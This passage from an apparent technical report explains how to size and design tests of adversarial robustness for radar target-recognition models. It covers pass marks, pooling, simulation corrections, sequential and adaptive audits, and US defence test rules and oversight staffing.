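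The inverse binomial method needs no approximation. For each sample size, software finds the lowest pass mark that a model with exactly 60% accuracy would reach at most 5% of the time, then checks how often a model with 70% accuracy would reach it. A test of 146 images with a pass mark of 98 meets both requirements. The three methods agree closely here, but only the inverse binomial method is reliable for thresholds near 100%. The no-failure plan is the simplest case of this method.

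To have a good chance of passing a small test, a system may need to be much more reliable than the requirement. The National Research Council calculated the true reliability a system needs for a 79% chance of passing a test designed to show 81% reliability with only 80% confidence. With 8 trials and no failures allowed, the system needs 97.1%. With 400 trials and a pass mark of 332 successes, about 84% is enough. For 50 trials the Council gives 88.5%, but that figure fits a pass mark of 43. With the stated mark of 44, the system needs about 90%.

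### Varying angle, range and clutter together

A single robust accuracy figure does not show the conditions in which a model fails. To find them, a tester could start from a baseline condition and change one factor at a time. A factorial design instead tests every combination of the factors and gives more information per image.

Two viewing angles, two ranges and two kinds of clutter make eight combinations. Freeman and Lillard planned a test of a submarine's mine detection with the same structure, using mine type, sonar pulse and sonar array as the factors. To detect a 10-point effect of any one factor with 90% confidence and 80% power, they needed 49 trials in each combination, or 392 in total. To detect a 20-point effect, they needed 96 in total.

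All 392 trials contribute to the estimate of each factor's effect, because half were run at each level of that factor. Changing one factor at a time would take 784 trials for the same precision, with 196 at the baseline and 196 for each of the three changes. It would also miss a model that is robust to steep angles alone and to woodland alone, but not to both together.

A tester can also estimate performance in each condition from fewer trials by using a model that links the conditions. The National Research Council gives the example of a missile fired at four distances, once with and once without smoke or other obscurants at each distance. Without a model, each of the eight shots estimates performance in its own condition with variance $\sigma^2$. If the effects of distance and obscurants are additive, the variance falls to $0.625\sigma^2$. If the miss distance also grows linearly with the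 distance to the target, the variance falls to between $0.275\sigma^2$ and $0.475\sigma^2$. The gain depends on the assumptions, and a wrong one biases the estimates. That risk is serious for recognition networks, because their accuracy can drop abruptly outside the training conditions.

Factorial counts also assume that each trial is independent, which is wrong for clutter. A radar can change its viewing angle from one image to the next, but the clutter changes only when the radar moves to another site. If accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons other than clutter type, a comparison of two open sites with two wooded ones is uncertain by ±20 points, however many images the tester takes at each. The tester therefore needs several sites for each kind of clutter, and should vary angle and range within every site so that differences between sites do not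 distort the measured effects of angle and range.

Defence testers also recommend replacing pass/fail results with measurements where possible. Freeman and Lillard planned a test of a chemical agent detector with four factors at two levels each. Recording only whether the detector responded within a minute required 224 trials, while recording its response time required 80. In a robustness test, the corresponding measurement would be the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each chip.

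### Claims matched to test sets

The table below gives test set sizes that would support six kinds of claim at 95% confidence, each about one trained model under one stated attack. The two rows with a margin of 5 points use the worst case of 50% robust accuracy. The rows about vehicle types in general assume 60% robust accuracy, a $\rho$ of 0.1 between images of one vehicle and a standard deviation of 10 points between campaigns. They also assume that each campaign uses different vehicles and that the images of each vehicle are evenly spaced around it. Nobody has measured $\rho$ or the standard deviation between campaigns for robust accuracy, so those rows show only orders of magnitude.

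| Claim | Images | Vehicles | Campaigns | MSTAR (3,203 chips, 14 vehicles) | SAMPLE (539 chips, 10 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure for the tested vehicles on this ground, ±5 points | 385 | those tested | 1 | yes, about ±2 | yes, about ±4, for its limited range of views |
| Each of ten classes, same vehicles and ground, ±5 points | 3,850 | 10 | 1 | BMP2 and T72 only, others ±6 to ±7 | no, about ±13 |
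| Each of ten classes at least 95%, same vehicles and ground, no failures | 590 | 10 | 1 | large enough | just too small, with about 54 per class |
| One vehicle type in general, on this ground, ±10 points | 360 | 12 | 1 | no, ±18 for BMP2 and T72, ±31 for others | no, about ±33 |
| One vehicle type in general, on varied ground, ±10 points | 600 | 24 | 8 | no, ±27 to ±37 | no, about ±38 |
| Ten vehicle types in general, on varied ground, ±10 points each | 6,000 | 240 | 8 | no | no |

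Halving the margin to ±5 points on varied ground quadruples all the numbers, so one vehicle type would need 2,400 images of 96 vehicles in 32 campaigns. If the tester has to estimate the spread between campaigns from only eight campaigns, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.36 and the planned ±10 becomes ±12.

MSTAR's small number of vehicles limits claims about other vehicles far more than its number of images does. Its 273 test chips of one T62 leave ±31 points of uncertainty about robust accuracy on T62s in general. Keeping only 36 of those chips, one every 10 degrees of azimuth, would widen the uncertainty to ±34 points, while using 36 chips from each of two T62s would narrow it to ±24.

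## Narrower estimates from few measured images

Testers who can't collect more chips can get more information from the ones they have by measuring how far each chip is from failing, pooling data across vehicle classes, adding simulated chips, or stopping a test as soon as the result is clear. These methods reduce only the error from having few images, so they don't make up for a missing vehicle or campaign. Researchers have applied the first method to adversarial robustness, but on photographs rather than radar images. The other three come from other fields, and no one appears to have published work that uses them to estimate robust accuracy in target recognition.

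### Recording the smallest change that fools the model

A pass/fail test at a budget of 8/255 gives the same result for a chip that fails at 1/255 and one that fails at 7/255. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the chip. The tester records the size of that change as the distance $d_i$ for every chip. One version of the attack works like PGD but shrinks its budget after each success and expands it otherwise.

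Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of chips whose distance exceeds it, so a single attack run gives robust accuracy at all budgets. Counting chips this way is no more precise at a given budget than a pass/fail test. The extra precision comes from an assumption about how the distances are spread. If they follow a normal curve with average $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ and its standard error are

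$$\hat R = \Phi(u), \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \varphi(u)\sqrt{\frac{1+u^2/2}{n}}, \qquad u = \frac{\bar d-\epsilon}{s},$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $u$ and $\varphi(u)$ is the curve's height there. With 50 chips and a robust accuracy of 60%, the standard error falls from 6.9 to 5.5 points, which would otherwise take 78 chips.

According to guidance for American defence testers, categorical responses carry 38 to 60% less information than continuous ones. This range agrees with a standard calculation for a normally distributed measurement reduced to pass or fail. For detecting a shift in the average, the loss is $1-\varphi(u)^2/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the pass rate, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $u$ is the standard normal quantile at $p$. The loss is 38% at a pass rate of 60% and 60% at a pass rate of about 87%. It is somewhat smaller for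 estimating robust accuracy, because a tester using the continuous measurement also has to estimate its spread.

AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, a page of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, similarly recommends that engineers who inspect structures for cracks use at least 30 cracks if the instrument records its signal and at least 60 if it records only hit or miss. Cracks that inspectors always find or always miss reveal little about where detection becomes unreliable, but their recorded signals still help. As with repeated images of one tank, inspecting 29 cracks twice doesn't give a sample of 58.

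The method fails if the distances do not follow the assumed curve. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of chips without an attack, so those chips have a distance of zero, and the other distances follow a normal curve centred on 8/255 with a standard deviation of 2/255. The true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 40%, but a normal curve fitted to all the distances gives 33%, and testing more chips does not correct this. Fitting the curve only to the chips that the model first classified correctly, then multiplying the result by clean accuracy, removes this error. Other departures from the curve are harder to detect with 50 chips.

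The attack can also fail to find the smallest change, which makes the distances too large. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, reduced this error by combining several minimum-norm attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. Their program repeatedly gives more computing effort to whichever attack improves the result most per unit of effort. They tested 30 defended models on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

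At RobustBench's usual limits on pixel changes, the combination was about as strong as AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks. On 13 models not used to design the combination, robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues warn that the combination can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients, because it uses only gradient-based attacks.

Model rankings also depended on the budget. When the budget limited the total size of the change to an image, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. When it limited the change to each pixel, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Part of this movement has little practical meaning because some models are nearly tied. Three of the ImageNet models scored 53.0%, 53.8% and 53.9% at the usual budget, each with a margin of error of about 3 points.

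A continuous outcome that takes less computation is the classification margin under an ordinary attack, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. A negative margin means the model got the image wrong. Testers can use margins to find the chips a model only just gets right, but comparing margins between models is risky because doubling all of a network's scores doubles every margin without changing any of its answers.

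### Pooling the classes

With only 50 image chips per class, chance can make a model look weak on a class it handles well. Partial pooling moves each class score towards the average across classes, and moves it further when the differences between classes appear to be mostly chance. Analysts use the same method to compare hospitals and schools, some of which have few patients or pupils.

The beta-binomial model assumes that the true class accuracies are draws from one beta distribution with average $\mu$. If class $c$ has $k_c$ correct chips out of $n_c$, its pooled estimate is

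$$\tilde R_c = \frac{k_c+\kappa\mu}{n_c+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau_c^2}-1,$$

where $\tau_c$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies between classes. The common average counts as much as $\kappa$ additional chips, and $\kappa$ is large when the classes are alike.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 33, 31, 28, 30, 35, 29, 32, 27, 34 and 21 chips in ten classes of 50. The average is 60%, and the variance of the ten percentages is 66.7 squared points. Sampling 50 chips per class would by itself produce a variance of 48. Subtracting this and applying a small correction leaves 19, so $\tau_c$ is about 4.4 points and $\kappa$ is 125.

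| Correct out of 50 | Class alone | Wilson 95% interval | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70% | 56.2% to 80.9% | 62.9% | 55.7% to 70.0% |
| 30 | 60% | 46.2% to 72.4% | 60.0% | 52.8% to 67.2% |
| 21 | 42% | 29.4% to 55.8% | 54.9% | 47.5% to 62.2% |

If the pooling model's assumption holds, the typical error of a class estimate falls from 6.9 to 3.7 points. But suppose the last class really is weak, with a true robust accuracy of 40%. Its pooled estimate is 15 points too high, and the pooled interval is much narrower than the Wilson interval but excludes the true value. A buyer who requires at least 50% in every class would reject the tested model based on the unpooled score and accept it based on the pooled one.

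The pooled intervals are also too narrow because they treat $\kappa$ as known. Ten classes are too few to estimate the spread between classes well, and in this example $\tau_c$ could be anything from 0 to about 13 points. If it were 13 points, the pooled estimate for the weak class would be 46% instead of 55%. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of $\kappa$, which widens the intervals.

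Pooling is reasonable only if the tester knows nothing beforehand that sets one class apart. A tester who knows that the T62 chips came from a different site, or that the model had fewer training images of that tank, shouldn't pool the T62 score with the rest. Reporting the unpooled scores next to the pooled ones shows readers which classes' scores changed most, and the tester can then collect new chips of those classes.

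### Correcting simulated results with measured ones

Software can simulate thousands of radar chips for much less than the cost of a flight, but a model may find simulated chips easier or harder than real ones. Prediction-powered inference uses a few measured chips to correct that error. The tester simulates a counterpart for each of the $n$ measured chips, with the same vehicle type and viewing angle, and also simulates $N$ further chips. The same attack runs on all of them. With $z_i$ for a measured result and $f_i$ for a simulated one, the estimate is

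$$\hat R_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the model withstands the attack on 70% of 10,000 simulated chips, on 60 of 100 measured chips, and on 72 of the simulated counterparts of those 100. Robust accuracy on the paired chips is therefore 12 points higher in simulation than in measurement, and subtracting this difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

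Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z-f)}{n}.$$

More simulated chips shrink only the first term. The second depends on how well the simulation predicts each measured result. If the two are unrelated, $\mathrm{Var}(z-f)$ is the sum of both variances, and the correction adds more noise than the simulated chips remove. A tuned version therefore multiplies the simulated results by a weight, which falls to zero when they are uninformative. With the best weight, the variance is

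$$\frac{R(1-R)}{n}\left(1-r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the measured and simulated results for the same chip. The first factor is the variance from the measured chips alone. With many simulated chips, the tester thus needs fewer measured ones by a share of about $r^2$. At $r = 0.67$, the 385 measured images for a margin of ±5 points fall to about 215.

The table shows half-widths for 100 measured and 10,000 simulated chips, assuming a true robust accuracy of 60% on measured chips and 70% on simulated ones.

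| Chips where both results agree | Correlation $r$ | Measured chips alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.67 | 9.6 points | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 66% | 0.27 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| 54% | 0 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Agreement on two thirds of the chips barely narrows the estimate, because unrelated results with these pass rates would agree on 54% by chance.

The tuned version does not fully protect the tester from a bad simulation, because the best weight is unknown and has to be estimated from the same few measured chips. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned version can do worse than the measured data alone. To do better on normally distributed data, it needs a correlation of at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or 0.14 with 50 measured cases. Arawjo studied language models that grade other models' answers and set a stricter rule, that $r^2$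 should be at least 0.4 for the correction to be worthwhile. Only the first row of the table meets this rule. Arawjo's software also will not calculate statistics with fewer than 15 human-graded cases.

Trials with robot arms give the closest physical evidence. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which a robot picked up about 120 real objects and the same tasks were simulated. In one experiment, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the 90% interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16.0 points, which saved over a quarter of the hardware trials. In another setting the correlation was about −0.05, and no version of the method improved on the real trials alone.

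A correlation of 0.72 would cut the number of trials needed by about half under Chen and colleagues' rule. The actual reduction was probably smaller because Badithela and colleagues used the plain correction and wider intervals that are valid at any sample size. They also tested control variates, a closely related method that weights the simulated results by their estimated correlation with the real ones. The control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew, because the method relies on a variance estimated from few pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes a similar combination of real and simulated trials for robot manipulation.

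Nobody appears to have measured $r$ for attacked radar chips, but a tester could do so by attacking one network on both chips of each of the 539 test pairs in SAMPLE and comparing the results. The correlation may be low, because attackers whose stand-in model learned from simulated images fooled real target models only half as often as those who used measured images. The correction also applies only to the kinds of chip that the pairs represent. Simulating a hundred different T62s doesn't help if all the measured pairs show the same vehicle, because the simulation's error on the others remains unknown.

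### Stopping when the result is clear

A fixed-size test uses its full number of images even if the model fails almost all of the first thirty. The sequential probability ratio test, which grew out of American ballistics testing during the Second World War, checks the evidence after every image. The tester chooses an unacceptable accuracy $R_0$ and a good one $R_1$. After $t$ images with $k$ correct, the likelihood ratio compares how well the two values explain the results:

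$$\Lambda_t = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-R_1}{1-R_0}\right)^{t-k}.$$

The test accepts the model when $\Lambda_t$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and rejects it when $\Lambda_t$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the risk of accepting a bad model and $\beta$ the risk of rejecting a good one.

For $R_0$ = 60%, $R_1$ = 70%, a 5% risk of false acceptance and a 20% risk of false rejection, each correct chip multiplies the ratio by 1.17 and each error multiplies it by 0.75. The test ends when the ratio reaches 16 or falls to 0.21. On average, this takes roughly 60 images if the true robust accuracy is 60%, roughly 90 if it is 70%, and about 100 if it is 65%, where the decision is hardest. The exact fixed-size test with the same error risks takes 146, so the sequential test saves between about a third and 60% of the images on average. An individual sequential test can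 run longer than the fixed-size one, so planners usually set a maximum number of images. Defence testers still make little use of sequential tests.

Measuring fewer images helps most in physical trials, where each additional image requires more flying time. The MSTAR images already exist, so stopping early saves only computing time. Scionis and colleagues describe a way to save computing time with minimum-norm attacks. If an attack that takes little compute already puts a new model's robust accuracy below a rival's at every budget, the tester can drop the new model, because a stronger attack could only lower its measured robust accuracy further. This rule accounts for error from the attack but not for error from the choice of images.

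Stopping early distorts the measured rate. Eighteen correct classifications in a row end the test above with a measured robust accuracy of 100%, but the test supports only the claim that the rate is above 60%. The images also need to be independent. If a tester presents one vehicle's chips in order of azimuth, the first 18 may cover only about 25 degrees, and a model that is strong in that sector would pass on those chips alone. Presenting the chips in random order makes such a streak much less likely.

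### Audits that choose their next image

The sequential test above assumes a fixed way of choosing images. An experienced tester would rather look for weaknesses, using the results so far to decide which angle or vehicle to try next. A tester who repeatedly checks an ordinary p-value during such a search will eventually find a "significant" failure in any model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat an audit as a series of bets against the claim that every sufficiently large subgroup has an accuracy of at least some threshold. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. After each case, the auditor multiplies the stake by the ratio of the result's probability under a lower accuracy to its probability at the threshold. If the claim is true, the stake can't grow on average, whichever subgroups the auditor picks. The probability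 that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor may stop at any moment and reject the claim if the stake has reached 20.

Suppose the threshold is 60% and the auditor bets on 40%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each success by two thirds, so the stake passes 20 once there are eight more failures than successes. This takes about 13 images on average in a subgroup with a true accuracy of 20%, and about 40 images in one with a true accuracy of 40%. Eight near-identical chips that all fail would also push the stake past 20, although they provide hardly more evidence than one chip.

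Passing such an audit proves much less than failing it. The auditor must fix a number of cases in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before reaching that number. A pass shows that this auditor's search was not finding a weak subgroup, but it shows that none exists only if the search would find one given enough cases. In simulations with science questions for a language model, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a weak subgroup, while an auditor that knew the subgroup in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it.

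The other tests used photographs of birds and a language model that extracts information from clinical notes. In radar recognition, the subgroups could be combinations of vehicle class and azimuth sector, so the method could help check whether a pooled estimate hides a weak class. The search can only choose among images the tester can obtain, so it can't find a weakness on a vehicle or at a site that the data don't include.

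## How small tests mislead acquisition decisions

The simplest way for a buyer to accept or reject a system based on its measured robust accuracy is to set a threshold, such as "at least 80% robust accuracy under the stated attack". On a test set of 50 chips, many systems whose true robust accuracy is below 80% pass, and a stricter pass mark rejects many systems that meet the requirement.

### A pass mark and its two errors

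Suppose the tester attacks 50 independent chips and the buyer accepts the system if it classifies at least 40 of them (80%) correctly. For a true robust accuracy $R$, a test of $n$ chips and a pass mark of $c$, the probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}R^{k}(1-R)^{n-k}.$$

A system with a true rate of 75% doesn't meet the requirement but passes 26% of the time. This chance of accepting a system that is too weak is the buyer's risk. A system with a true rate of 85% meets the requirement but fails 12% of the time, which is the supplier's risk. Raising the pass mark lowers the buyer's risk but raises the supplier's, so lowering both requires a larger test.

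| True robust accuracy | Pass mark 40 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 97 of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 26% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 58% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| 85% | 88% | 52% | 22% | 38% |
| 90% | 99% | 88% | 62% | 91% |
| 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% | almost 100% |

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 80%, the tester needs 45 of 50 chips correct, because a system at exactly 80% reaches that score only 4.8% of the time. But a system at 90% passes only 62% of the time, and a supplier who wants a 90% chance of passing needs a true rate of almost 94%. A zero-failure test of 14 chips would also demonstrate 80%, but a system at 90% would pass it only 23% of the time.

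A test of 112 chips that requires 97 correct keeps the buyer's risk at 5% and passes a system with a true robust accuracy of 90% about 91% of the time. But it rejects most systems with a true robust accuracy of 85%. Accepting nine in ten of those at the same buyer's risk would take about 500 chips.

The share of accepted systems that are too weak also depends on the quality of the systems that suppliers offer. If half of those offered have a true rate of 75% and half 85%, about 23% of those that pass the 40-chip mark are too weak. Raising the mark to 45 chips cuts that share to 3% but rejects 78% of the good systems.

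All these figures assume independent chips. If the 50 chips instead show five vehicles of one type, ten chips each, the chips of one vehicle are correlated, and we can set that correlation at 0.1, as in the earlier sample-size calculations. If accuracy varies between vehicles according to a beta distribution, a system that averages 80% over all vehicles of the type then gets at least 45 chips right about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If all 50 chips show a single vehicle, the probability is 30%, because that vehicle may be an easy one. A tester who overlooked the clustering would report 95% confidence in all three cases.

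Retests raise the buyer's risk too. A system at 75% has a 60% chance of passing at least once in three attempts at the 40-chip mark, each on new chips. At the 45-chip mark, a system at exactly 80% has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The supplier may be acting in good faith, since an engineer who retrains the network between attempts may well believe the new version is better.

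### Choosing between bidders

A buyer can also choose the bidder with the highest score, but a small test can rank a worse system first. Suppose bidder A's system has a true robust accuracy of 60% and bidder B's has 55%. If the tester uses a separate set of 50 chips for each, B scores higher 27% of the time, and the two tie another 7%. With 274 chips each, the size of a typical MSTAR class, B still scores higher 11% of the time.

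Testing both systems on the same chips makes it much less likely that the worse one scores higher. If system A's true robust accuracy is 60%, system B's is 55%, and they disagree on 15% of chips, B scores higher about 13% of the time with 50 shared chips and about 1% with 274. Adding bidders makes the best system harder to identify. With one system at 60%, four at 55% and separate chips for each, the best system scores highest only about 40% of the time with 50 chips per system, or about 70% with 274.

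Picking the model that leads on the test is still the best choice if the bids are otherwise equal. Compared with always choosing A, a buyer who tosses a coin between A and B loses 2.5 points of robust accuracy on average. A buyer who picks the leader after testing the models on separate sets of 50 chips, and tosses a coin only for a tie, loses about 1.5 points, so the small test improves the average result by about one point. It would be a mistake to pay a large premium for the leader or to expect its test score in service, because the winner was probably also lucky.

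More chips from the same site don't remove all of the risk. If each system's accuracy varies between campaigns by 10 points, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two systems, as assumed earlier, B would beat A in about 13% of campaigns even with unlimited chips.

The Pentagon has recently asked industry for better ways to compare AI models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants a test system that can attack models automatically, does not systematically favor any vendor or model design, and establishes what a good score is. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) adds that the benchmarks must resist gaming and distinguish different levels of performance. The call includes adversarial prompts, which suggests it is aimed mostly at language models, but the statistical problem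 is the same for target recognition. The requirement to distinguish levels of performance can't be checked until it specifies how large a difference the benchmarks must detect. By the earlier power calculation, telling 60% from 55% takes about 470 shared images, but telling 60% from 50% takes only about 120.

Requiring a system to perform "as well as" a human or the system it replaces can also mislead. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that such requirements are ambiguous because they don't specify whether the comparison is with the average human or the best, or with average or peak performance. The baseline also has sampling error. If human analysts classify 40 of 50 attacked chips correctly, their true accuracy could be from 67% to 89%.

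### What American test rules ask for

The main US rule for operational tests of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. Operational tests check whether a system works in realistic use, usually after the developer's own tests. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the kind of training that target recognition uses, and leaves out generative AI until test methods mature.

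It lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" alongside accuracy as a measure of an AI model. Tests of survivability and lethality must include evasion, in which an opponent alters inputs to fool a model. Testers must also consider that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models, the seed variation discussed earlier.

The strongest safeguard is the independent test set. It must share no images with the development data, testers must not give it to the developers, and it must contain new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones. These rules prevent developers from tuning a model to the final test. But the "no common instance" rule doesn't guarantee independence, because a random split of MSTAR could satisfy it while leaving near-duplicates in both sets. The rules also allow the independent set to be entirely synthetic, and nobody has measured how well simulated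 chips predict a model's resistance to attack on real ones.

Test size comes up in only one passage of the manual, where the independent test set is expected to grow until it covers the relevant operating conditions "with statistical significance". Significance describes the result of a hypothesis test, so the phrase doesn't determine a sample size without a stated difference, confidence level and unit of independence. The passage is also in a list of things that testing "may include". The manual's procedures set no sample size, confidence interval or pass mark. Each service's operational test agency sets its own criteria for an adequate test, such as how far the test data differ from the training data or how well they match the operating environment.

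The same list allows repeated training and validation until the model reaches the required performance. That is ordinary engineering practice as long as the developers use their own data, and the withheld test set then gives an unbiased check. If developers tried again on withheld data after every failure, the retest arithmetic above would apply.

The guidebook of February 2025 covers the earlier, developmental stage. It asks testers to verify that the test portion of the data is statistically similar to the rest and "sufficient in size, coverage, and representativeness", but that passage gives no minimum size. It describes setting aside 10 to 30% of the data as common practice, which doesn't guarantee precise estimates when the whole collection is small. For a collection of 500 chips, that would leave 50 to 150 for testing, and the table above shows how different the decisions from those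 two sizes could be.

The guidebook also advises testing average and worst-case performance separately, because a learned model can fail abruptly between two conditions that it handles well. Robust accuracy averages each chip's worst case, so a model can score 80% and still fail on every chip in a whole sector of azimuths. For worst cases, the guidebook recommends red-teaming, in which testers search for failures and use each result to choose the next attempt. This search can expose a weakness with few images, but the share of failures it finds is not an estimate of how often the system fails.

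The rules have changed little since then. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the Department of War's new name, includes changes up to July 2026. It shows none to Manual 5000.101, though it does show a new manual on developmental tests of cyber security, issued in February 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records no later edition of the AI guidebook between February 2025 and April 2026. It does record that the department replaced its system for setting requirements in January 2026, and the guidebook's advice on writing testable requirements refers to the old system.

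### The capacity to check

The rules leave test size to judgement, so much depends on whether someone with the right expertise reviews each plan. The Pentagon has an independent office for this review, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The office also wrote Manual 5000.101, and its director must approve exceptions to the manual for programmes on the office's oversight list.

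In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days, though staffing recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026).

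Hegseth's stated reasons were cost and speed. He estimated savings of $300 million a year and wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He also projected gains in lethality, readiness and efficiency.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields where they lacked expertise. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

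One of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, which is closely related to the radar attacks in this report because jamming and false scatterers can both mislead a sensor. The reorganisation also eliminated the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

The gap is widest in rapid acquisition, a route that skips some traditional steps and is outside the office's formal legal mandate. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 active rapid-acquisition efforts. The whole list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests or cancelled programmes. Breaking Defense instead reports that the list started at 173 and the office then removed 90, but GAO's summary gives 173 as the 2025 list, which fits the Military Times version.

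These numbers cover weapons of every kind, and GAO did not report how many of the rapid efforts use AI. Military Times also notes that the auditors found a risk but no confirmed case of a fielded system with an undetected problem. That absence is weak evidence either way, because the office's own assessments are one of the main ways such a problem would be found. In practice, a programme could accept a target-recognition system based on 50 chips of one vehicle without an outside statistician seeing the plan.

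### The case for fielding sooner

The table of pass rates doesn't include the risk of waiting for a large test set. If troops use an inferior system in the meantime, each month of delay exposes them to its failures. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, when he said the department would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In a January 2026 speech, he went further and argued that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than fielding it with imperfect alignment.

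The evidence a buyer needs depends on what the new system would replace. Suppose the software now in service keeps 40% of its accuracy under a certain attack, and a new system gets 35 of 50 chips right under the same attack. The 95% confidence interval for the new system's accuracy runs from 56% to 81%. The test can't show that the new system meets an 80% requirement, but it does show a clear improvement on the vehicles and terrain tested. Rejecting the new system because the test can't confirm 80% would leave troops with the worse one.

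Many defenders of faster fielding also want more testing, spread over the system's life. The Department of War's January 2026 memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, lists "continuous test and evaluation" as part of the department's AI strategy. GAO has supported part of this approach. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and collect user feedback throughout development. The department fully or partly accepted 12 of the 13 recommendations.

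Use in the field can also provide images of new vehicles, sites and seasons, which a small test set lacks most. In the earlier calculations, this variety reduced uncertainty far more than extra chips of the same tank. Once analysts have confirmed what each image shows, testers can run the contract's attack on those images and update the estimate. Manual 5000.101 supports this by requiring a monitoring plan and criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests.

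Monitoring has serious limits as a substitute for testing robustness, though. Images taken in combat don't come with correct labels, and a tank that the software missed may leave no record. The system's own confidence is also unreliable. The Air Force's missile detector was 90% confident but right only about a quarter of the time. An opponent may also save an attack for when it matters most, so months of good accuracy in service may mean only that nobody has attacked yet.

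To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% during monitoring, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, analysts need about 110 independent labelled images, roughly as many as in the larger acceptance test above. Fielding a system early postpones the cost of collecting and labelling those images but doesn't remove it.

The monitoring itself may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, in which three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. Because the survey is small, the 95% interval for the share of projects whose officials did not know would run from 11% to 60%, even if the ten were a random draw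 from the Pentagon's more than 300.

Early fielding is therefore most defensible when the new system clearly beats the old one, its errors have limited consequences, and the programme has already paid for labelling and a scheduled next test. The case for early fielding is much weaker when the system directs weapons at vehicles, because an opponent has a strong reason to prepare an attack on the system in advance.

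### What a contract can specify

A requirement of "at least 80% robust accuracy" omits almost all the factors that determine the errors above. The terms in the table would specify them. The numbers come from the 112-chip test, adjusted for a correlation of 0.1 between chips of the same vehicle.

| Term | Example | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | the 95% lower bound on robust accuracy must be at least 80% | chance in the draw of chips |
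| Unit of independence | four chips from each of 37 vehicles, 90 degrees apart, with at least 128 of the 148 correct | correlated chips |
| Campaigns | several sites absent from the training data, with a score for each | dependence on one site |
| Attack | budget, number of steps and attacker's knowledge, with freedom to adapt to the defence | a weak attack |
| Model | one trained network, fixed before the test starts | picking the best version |
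| Retests | a stated maximum, always on new chips, with a pass mark that accounts for them | repeated attempts |
| Records | the result, azimuth, serial number and site of every chip | errors that only a later analysis would reveal |

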